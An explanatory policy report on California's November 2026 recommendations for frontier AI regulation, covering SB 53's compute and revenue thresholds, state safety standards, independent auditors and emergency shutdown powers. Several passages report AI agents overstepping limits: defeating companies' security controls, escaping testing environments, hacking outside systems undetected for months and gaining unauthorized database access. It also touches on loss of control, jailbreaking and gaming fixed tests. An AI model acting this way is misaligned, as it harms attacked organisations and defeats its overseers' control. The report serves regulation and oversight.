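# California's November 2026 recommendations on AI safety standards and emergency shutdown powers

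## How the recommendations came about

On 18 November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report on how the state should regulate the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) wrote it, with advice from four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists the main proposals. The state would write baseline safety standards for AI developers, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. State officials could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order the immediate shutdown of a model.

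The report advises the California Legislature, and its recommendations can bind companies only if lawmakers pass a bill and the governor approves it. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026), an article from the news organisation CalMatters. He also planned an executive order to let state agencies start preparing before the bills pass. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to approve the bills. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on".

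### Frontier models and California's reach

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions or work as an agent that carries out computer tasks step by step with little supervision. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

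Under California's present law, SB 53, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, which takes computing operations, mostly multiplications and additions. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a good AI processor, would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once. The count is useful for a law because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, although it doesn't directly measure danger.

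California's rules on such models matter elsewhere because so many of the developers are in the state. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which led to the November report, Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there. A June 2025 release by the Governor of California (2025) gave the same figure, so it may be somewhat out of date, but nobody disputes the concentration. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells access to it around the world, so if Californian law requires the company to test that model or be able to stop it, the requirement also affects customers in Ohio and Japan.

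Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's SB 53. In *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the governor's office called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Two of the central ideas in the November report, outside audits and a means of shutting models down, had already reached Newsom's desk in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district is home to the most prominent AI companies, wrote the bill. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, summarizes it. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to submit to safety audits by outside monitors and to build a "kill switch"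 to shut a model off in an emergency. They would also have faced clearer legal liability if their technology caused harm.

The bill divided Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers, though not all, fought it fiercely. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto letter, he agreed with Wiener that the state should require safety protocols and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that by restricting what large companies could develop, the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

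Newsom agreed that frontier models should be regulated but rejected the bill that would have done it. He needed a lighter form of regulation, and he asked a group of academics and other AI experts to advise on one.

### Transparency first

The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March 2025. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists what it asked lawmakers to consider:

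- requiring AI companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities
- having an independent third party evaluate the models
- protecting whistleblowers
- assessing the need for a system to inform the government of harmful models

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June. The working group did not endorse a particular bill or address the kill switch.

All four items in the draft are ways of getting information out of AI companies, and none would stop a company from building or releasing anything. The working group wanted policy to follow evidence, which is a reason to start with disclosure. The company that trained a frontier model has most of the available knowledge about its abilities and failures, and lawmakers who try to write detailed technical rules without that knowledge may well write bad ones. Disclosure also burdens a developer much less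 than a rule about how to build the model. But transparency alone does not give a state the power to act on a danger it learns about from a company's disclosures.

The working group also argued in its report that California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders", according to Government Technology. At the time, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package.

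Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned much of this advice into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, comply with what they have published, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it. Lost Coast Outpost calls SB 53 a compromise, "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". That is a fair description, since the law has no requirements for outside audits or shutdowns.

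### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, having decided that SB 53, in force for less than nine months, was not enough. The order's preamble lists his reasons. Individuals had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons. AI agents, sometimes alone and sometimes together, had worked to defeat AI companies' security controls and to hack other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. People in the industry, including company leaders, were asking for slower development and stricter rules. Newsom expected no action from the federal government, which he blamed on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders".

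A governor's executive order is an instruction to the state's own agencies and does not ordinarily create new duties for private companies. This one created none. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) made the point that the order did not require a shutoff and only asked experts to consider one. Newsom told GovOps to speed up its work under SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI auditors that he had signed earlier that month. He also gave the agency until 16 November to send him recommendations, developed with national experts and in consultation with Cal OES, on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changing state law. The recommendations had to cover at least four possible changes:

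- Every large frontier developer would have an independent verification organization (IVO) on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and has annual gross revenue above $500 million. An IVO is a body that the state approves to assess AI models and developers for safety risks.
- Developers would need independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that they already have to file.
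- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would check on an ongoing basis that it works.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it.

Feasibility means whether a developer can build what is proposed, and efficacy means whether it would work. Newsom did not ask GovOps to estimate what the changes would cost the industry, although he had based his veto two years earlier on harm to innovation.

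GovOps went further than the order required, as the words "at least" allowed. Under the second item in the order, an IVO would have judged which standards were adequate for checking a developer's documents. GovOps instead recommended that the state set baseline standards itself. The order also covered creating and testing a shutdown switch, and the November report adds a state power to order its use. The recommended cap on AI that designs AI is not in the order.

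### The agencies and the four experts

GovOps, led by Secretary Nick Maduros, is the state agency that includes California's Department of Technology. It will also license the auditors, so its advice on auditing concerned a system it would have to run. Cal OES, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, was involved because it already receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

Newsom named the outside experts on 23 September, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

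- Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, and was the first person to serve as the White House's chief digital officer. He sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
- Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
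- Alondra Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study. She is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which she ran under President Biden.
- Rob Reich is a professor at Stanford University who studies the governance of frontier science and technology. He is a former senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute, a federal body.

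The announcement came 54 days before the deadline. According to the governor, GovOps developed the report and consulted the expert panel and Cal OES. It is therefore a document of Newsom's administration rather than the finding of an independent commission. Some press accounts nevertheless credit the panel with drawing up the recommendations.

The experts also already favored regulation. All four welcomed the project in statements that Newsom's office released with their names. Nelson wrote that the order asked the right questions, "not whether to govern AI, but how". Hadfield called the need for independent oversight urgent. Choosing supporters was reasonable for a group that had less than two months to work out how a set of rules might operate, but their support carries more weight on the design of the rules than on whether the state should have them.

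### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Newsom's order included outside audits and a kill switch, both of which were in SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Kuang (2026) called this a "change of tune" in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The four changes he asked GovOps to examine do not include the third part of SB 1047, clearer legal liability for harm.

Newsom's explanation is that circumstances had changed. When he wrote the veto letter, AI agents escaping their developers' control were mostly something researchers warned about. By September 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. On this account his principle had not changed, since he had already written in 2024 that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. The difference was that he could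 now cite actual incidents, though none had been catastrophic.

AI companies had also become more open to outside monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included third-party monitoring in a public call for slower AI development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to it. This partly weakens the 2024 objection, at least for audits, because a legal requirement adds little cost for a company that already plans to do what it requires. Newsom also had political reasons. Public alarm was growing, President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", and Newsom is a likely candidate for president in 2028.

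His answer to his own earlier worry about innovation is less convincing. He argues in the order that SB 53 and California's other technology laws prove that economic growth is compatible with "appropriate guardrails". But SB 53 was less than nine months old and mainly requires companies to disclose and report, so it is weak evidence of what it would cost a developer to keep auditors on its premises or to halt a model on the state's command.

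### The proposals in brief

The list below draws on the November press release and on two news summaries, Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) and Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The items on coverage and on corrective-action orders come from supporters' descriptions of the report in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). GovOps recommends:

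- coverage of companies that invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue
- baseline safety and security standards set by the state
- mandatory independent auditors, under licences that the state can revoke
- a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service
- reports of most critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
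- risk containment protocols, meaning tested ways to restrict or stop a model at several levels
- emergency shutdown orders
- corrective-action orders, which would make a company fix a breach
- disclosure of the computing power that developers use to automate AI research
- authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors without human input

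## Which developers would be covered

GovOps built its recommendations on SB 53, so which companies they would cover depends on that law's definitions and GovOps's proposed changes to them.

### The two tests in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad set of data, so a large model that only forecasts the weather would not count. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. A frontier developer counts as large if its gross revenue in the preceding calendar year was above $500 million.

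The revenue figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. A developer that earns almost nothing but belongs to a large technology group therefore counts as large. An outside investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the developer.

The company's size matters because SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that breaks the law by hiding an incident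 faces no civil penalty under it.

The Legislature set these limits to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also wrote into the law that these companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, which might require more legislation.

### Counting operations

SB 53 sets no method for counting operations. Engineers usually estimate them with a simple formula:

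operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model is trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

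6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

The model is 10% short of the threshold. But SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever scored well when the model attempted tasks). If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on these, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, perhaps months after the original training run.

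SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and fine-tunes it slightly, as a hospital might, therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer, although the law could be clearer about this.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that only a few models had exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The law firm Orrick wrote in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that as computing advances and investment continues, the law could cover more developers without any change to its text.

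### What GovOps would change

GovOps recommends two additions to these definitions. A company that spends more than a set amount on frontier AI research would count as a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. A model able to cause catastrophic harm would count as a frontier model even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

GovOps leaves the amount of spending open. Lawmakers will also have to decide which costs to include, since a laboratory's budget may cover chips, rented computing, salaries and running the products it already sells. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Her summary of it, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), describes large frontier developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

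The test for dangerous capability is open as well. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is an obvious starting point. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
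- carried out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers could not use SB 53's main definition of catastrophic risk in a capability test without changing it, because the test would be circular. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and the new test would define a frontier model partly by its catastrophic risk. The definition in the law's whistleblower provisions would avoid this problem because it refers to foundation models instead. Lawmakers would also need to rewrite the definition of a frontier developer, which also depends on computing power. These changes would not be difficult to draft, but it is harder to decide who judges whether a model is dangerous enough, which tests they use, and at what point in its development they judge it.

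Quotations from the report say the baseline standards would apply to "all large frontier AI developers". The governor's press release describes a much wider reach. One of its headline items is "Baseline standards for all AI developers", and Newsom refers in the text to standards that "all AI companies must follow". The report's wording is more reliable, because the press release is a summary for the public and Newsom's executive order had asked about on-site auditors for large frontier developers only. GovOps would also have had little reason to recommend a spending test or a capability test for bringing in more companies if the standards already applied to every AI developer. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model would therefore have no new duties under the baseline standards.

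### Four cases

The companies and all the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | Frontier research spending | Under SB 53 | Under GovOps's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $12 billion | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $1 billion | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Large frontier developer, if the spending threshold is below $1 billion |
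| Maker of an efficient model | 4 × 10^25 | $800 million | $300 million | Outside the law | Large frontier developer, if the model could cause catastrophic harm |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million, in a group earning $12 billion | $400 million | Large frontier developer on paper | Large frontier developer on paper |

The established laboratory passes both of SB 53's tests, so for this company GovOps would change the duties but not the coverage.

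The spending test makes a real difference for the start-up, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a frontier model before it has any revenue. The usual reason for exempting companies with low revenue is that they can't afford compliance, which is not believable of a company with a $1 billion research budget. The practical drawback of a spending test is that private companies don't normally publish detailed research accounts, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to label some of its research as something else.

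The maker of the efficient model resembles the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 operations. Yet tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety restrictions). This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can have weak safeguards. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's models would meet a capability test, and weak safeguards can lead to catastrophe only if a model is capable enough to be misused to cause one.

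The foreign developer in the table publishes its model's weights, the parameters produced by training, so anyone can download and run the model themselves. SB 53 has no exemption for such open-weight models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which fits an open-weight release. The law is also not limited by its text to companies based in California, so it reaches developers in Texas or China, subject to constitutional limits on how far a state can regulate outside its borders. This developer counts as large because of its parent group's revenue.

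GovOps's proposals would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. California's attorney general can sue a foreign company, but collecting a penalty is hard if the company has no assets in the United States, and the state could hardly place auditors in a Chinese company's office without its cooperation. The state has more influence over a foreign company that wants to sell to Californian customers. With open weights, even a cooperative developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and the Californian businesses running those copies would not be frontier developers. The proposals would therefore bind domestic laboratories more tightly than foreign open-weight ones, however the definitions are worded.

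An explicit exemption for open-weight models would make it clear that the state cannot reach some of their developers, but it would also exempt American developers whom the state can reach. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to the group that advised Newsom, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggested exempting open-source developers as one option. They judged that open-source systems were clearly beneficial on balance at the time, but said lawmakers should be able to revise any exemption if that balance changed.

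### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Arnold and Bernardo argue that a good threshold is clear, measurable and verifiable, and tracks the risk the law is meant to address. They think training compute, the computing power used to train a model, meets these criteria best, even if the exact number is as arbitrary as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and an outsider can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran.

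Compute also matters after training, because a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more computing power each time it responds (inference compute). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, cites early rules based on pre-training compute, which is used in the first and broadest stage of training, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Reinforcement learning and inference compute have since become relatively more important. SB 53 avoids half of this problem by counting reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count inference. Arnold and Bernardo reasonably reply that, with the same inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better.

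A more serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model with only 10^25 operations after about four and a half years. The fixed threshold would still cover the older model but not the equally capable new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

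A developer can also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance after training, lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. SB 53's rule on later training covers only some of these techniques. A developer can also get similar abilities with much less compute through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a stronger one.

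A capability test avoids all of these problems because it measures what the model can do, however the developer made it. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether its training took 10^26 operations or a tenth of that. Arnold and Bernardo favor compute thresholds but agree that capability evaluations correspond more closely to risk and adapt better to future developments.

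A developer can't know the result of a capability test until the model exists and somebody has tested it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell early and simply if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test does badly on all of these counts. Its result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer below the compute threshold would also have a reason not to test, because the result could bring it under the law.

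It makes sense to use both compute and capability, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had advised against relying on compute alone, but how lawmakers combine them matters a great deal. Arnold and Bernardo would filter models by compute first and then evaluate their capabilities, so testers could focus on a small group of large models. GovOps would use capability to add models from outside that group. This would catch more dangers, but it leaves open who must test the many models below 10^26 operations.

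A lower compute threshold would answer part of that question by giving the state a larger group of known developers. *RTFB*, a commentary on AB 1 (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the bill would cut the threshold to 10^25. The European Union already presumes that models above that level pose systemic risks. But a threshold of 10^25 will also cover more models that are ordinary by today's standards, and this problem will grow as computing becomes cheaper. Applying the heaviest duties only to companies with high revenue or research spending would limit the problem.

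Either number will need regular revision. The Department of Technology must deliver its first review by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a faster process: an agency would update the definitions itself, and a clause in the law would confine it to the most advanced or dangerous models. This seems better suited to a technology that can make a threshold outdated in a few years.

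### What a covered company would have to do

Under GovOps's proposals, a large frontier developer would have to:

- meet the state's baseline standards
- give independent auditors continuing access
- pay the surcharge on audit fees
- report critical safety incidents sooner
- respect the wider whistleblower protections
- maintain a risk containment protocol
- obey emergency shutdown orders
- comply with corrective-action orders or contest them in court
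- disclose the computing power it uses for automated AI research
- stay within any cap on recursive self-improvement

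## Safety standards set by the state

Under SB 53, each large frontier developer writes its own safety rules and must follow them. GovOps recommends that the state write minimum rules for all these developers.

### What SB 53 requires now

The main document under SB 53 is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the framework must address. The developer has to explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights from theft.

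SB 53 also requires two kinds of report:

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Cal OES, in confidence |

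Every transparency report gives basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The confidential summaries cover the period before release, when a developer may use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish anything about it.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. A large frontier developer risks one if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than an hour. Penalties for several violations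 could total more, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a developer skips a promised test on three models, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or three.

### How a weak framework can be lawful

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the framework, two employees with no training in biology will ask the model 50 questions, and the company will add safeguards only if the model answers all 50 correctly. The next model gets 47 right, so the company releases it without adding safeguards and truthfully publishes the result.

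If the framework also covers the other required topics, the company has probably complied with SB 53, because it published a framework, followed it and misled nobody. The attorney general could argue that such a poor plan is not a framework, since the law defines one as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But that argument would be hard to win, because SB 53 sets no qualifications for testers and no score at which safeguards become compulsory.

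Now suppose a rival promises to test its model on 2,000 questions from a team of outside biologists, runs short of time and stops at 1,500. The rival tested its model far more thoroughly, but the attorney general can sue only the rival. SB 53 therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise against ambitious promises. A developer can also weaken an existing promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

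Lawmakers knew they were passing a modest law. A California Assembly committee's analysis called the bill a "light-touch approach". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

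### What the first year showed

On 10 November 2026, eight days before the GovOps report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the purpose of each component of the law, how SB 53 handles it and what trade-offs officials face. It is a policy analysis for the people who implement such laws, so it is better evidence on the law's design than on whether the law has made any model safer.

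Singer and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose enough for others to check it.

The evidence from the first year is mostly about the risks. Singer and colleagues note that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These dangers were largely hypothetical when the law passed. They also list how much detail companies should have to give in their frameworks as one of the choices California makes as it implements the law. Requiring more detail would at least expose the two untrained testers in the weak framework described above to public criticism.

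The November 2026 recommendations are to build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step for later policies to build on. Some contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic, another works for Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

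Singer and colleagues describe an approach that lets government bodies verify companies' claims. But ARI objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The text of the law supports ARI's objection, because Cal OES receives summaries and incident reports but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

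*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an independent assessment published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management standards. It gives the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 resulting judgements. The assessment shows that outsiders can grade a framework's content in some detail. However, it measures what companies commit to on paper, and a company with an excellent framework may still ignore it.

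The state has produced little evidence of its own so far. Cal OES does not have to begin its yearly summaries of incident reports until 1 January 2027, so GovOps recommended stricter rules before the law's own reporting system had completed a cycle. This criticism is less serious because the reports were not the only evidence. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 were public knowledge, and the text of the law plainly sets no minimum standard.

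### What GovOps proposes

GovOps recommends state standards for safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones, according to Lost Coast Outpost. These would be minimum standards, so a developer could promise more in its own framework. In the biological weapons example, a safety standard might require testers with relevant expertise and specify when safeguards become mandatory. A security standard might set out who can copy a model's weights, and a transparency standard might list what a risk summary must contain.

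Independent auditors would check compliance at every stage from training to deployment, according to the California governor's press release. The timing would differ from that of SB 53, which ties the transparency report to a model's release. Several of the agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them, so a check at release would have come too late. Thieves can also steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them.

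ARI (2026) has proposed a similar change at the federal level, in which government examiners would confirm both that a developer follows its framework and that the framework is adequate. ARI argues that if companies may define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". This slightly overstates the problem, which is that the company alone decides what to promise. SB 53 does make those promises enforceable.

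The research organisation RAND studied how regulators enforce security standards in high-risk sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements that such a system needs:

- leadership and institutional capacity
- security requirements
- verification of compliance
- means of enforcement

SB 53's enforcement is weak, and the law lacks set requirements and routine verification. GovOps would add both. RAND's study was about protecting AI models from theft and attack, so its lessons apply most directly to the security standards. Engineers have much more experience securing computer systems than judging what a general-purpose model might do.

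### Who would write the standards

The press release refers only to "the state" and does not name an agency that would set the standards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a supporter quoted by the Governor of California, describes the proposal as giving the state authority to create mandatory minimum standards. On that reading, the Legislature would pass a law granting that authority, and an agency would write the standards.

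GovOps is an obvious candidate because it will license the auditors, and it would be awkward for a different agency to write the rules those auditors check. Its Department of Technology already reviews the definitions in SB 53. Cal OES has the incident reports, which would show a standard-setter where existing safeguards fail, but its main work is disaster response. Lawmakers could also create a new body, which could recruit specialists for this one job but would take longer to start work. A proposed ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would have set up an independent California AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier companies.

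An agency could revise the standards much more easily than the Legislature can revise a law. A California agency normally changes a regulation by publishing a draft, taking public comments for at least 45 days and answering them. A separate state office then checks that the regulation is lawful and clear. The whole process often takes most of a year, which is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. Agencies can adopt emergency regulations much faster, but these expire after about six months unless the agency renews them or makes them permanent.

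Lawmakers would also have to decide how much freedom to give the agency. In California the Legislature can delegate policy details if it settles the fundamental questions itself and gives enough guidance. A law that told an agency only to "make AI safe" would invite a court challenge, but naming the risks, companies and stages of development it covered would make it much safer from one. The Legislature would have to set the penalty for breaking a standard too, and the present ceiling of $1 million would be a weak deterrent. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, another supporter quoted by the Governor of California, noted that GovOps had expressly left the Legislature to decide who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

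Standards also need enough staff to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a federal plan that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The center's capacity to keep up would therefore limit how well the requirement worked. California could avoid this flaw by making developers wait until a check is finished, but then a slow regulator would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

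### Redacted and unredacted documents

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to send that version to the state, so officials cannot readily tell whether a redaction is justified.

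GovOps would give the government the unredacted reports and let it order a developer to remove redactions from the public version. The case for the first power is stronger, because regulators cannot judge whether a safeguard is adequate if the company has blacked out its description. Sharing the full text with them also keeps the company's secrets from the public, as long as the state keeps the text confidential.

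The state could fail to keep developers' unredacted safety documents confidential. A collection of them from every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments. The law may also leave some of them open to public request. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request documents that state agencies hold. The exemption does not mention unredacted frameworks or transparency reports. Developers might be able to rely on general protections for trade secrets, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by extending the exemption.

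Ordering publication is riskier because nobody can make a trade secret confidential again. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the United States Supreme Court held that a government that discloses trade secrets after promising confidentiality may have to compensate their owner. A California law could reduce that risk by specifying in advance when the state may order disclosure and by letting developers challenge an order in court before it takes effect. Separating results from methods would also help. The public can learn that a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 100 attempts without seeing the questions, which might be useful to a terrorist.

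### Whether the science is ready for binding standards

The main objection to state standards is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares five governance proposals from industry, academia, civil society and government and finds no consensus on which techniques best reduce AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the available safeguards as "nascent" and documents their limitations. Testing is also difficult because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, whereas a car has a limited range of uses that an inspector can try. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) lists this difficulty among the problems California faces as it comes to rely on evaluators.

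A bad standard could do harm. If the state required a particular set of questions about biological weapons, developers would have a reason to train their models to do well on them. A model might then refuse the required questions but still help someone who phrased the request differently. The developer would still be certified as compliant, and its safety staff would have spent their time getting that certification.

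This is a good argument against detailed tests and fixed scores, but it is much weaker against rules that don't depend on reliable measurements of a model's abilities. For example, the state could require developers to restrict access to model weights, keep records of what their agents do, and test a model before using it widely inside the company.

The immaturity of the science also counts against the present system, because SB 53 leaves it to the company that built a model to decide whether the model is dangerous. If experts can't reliably tell, the company can't either. Weak tests may justify wider safety margins rather than fewer rules.

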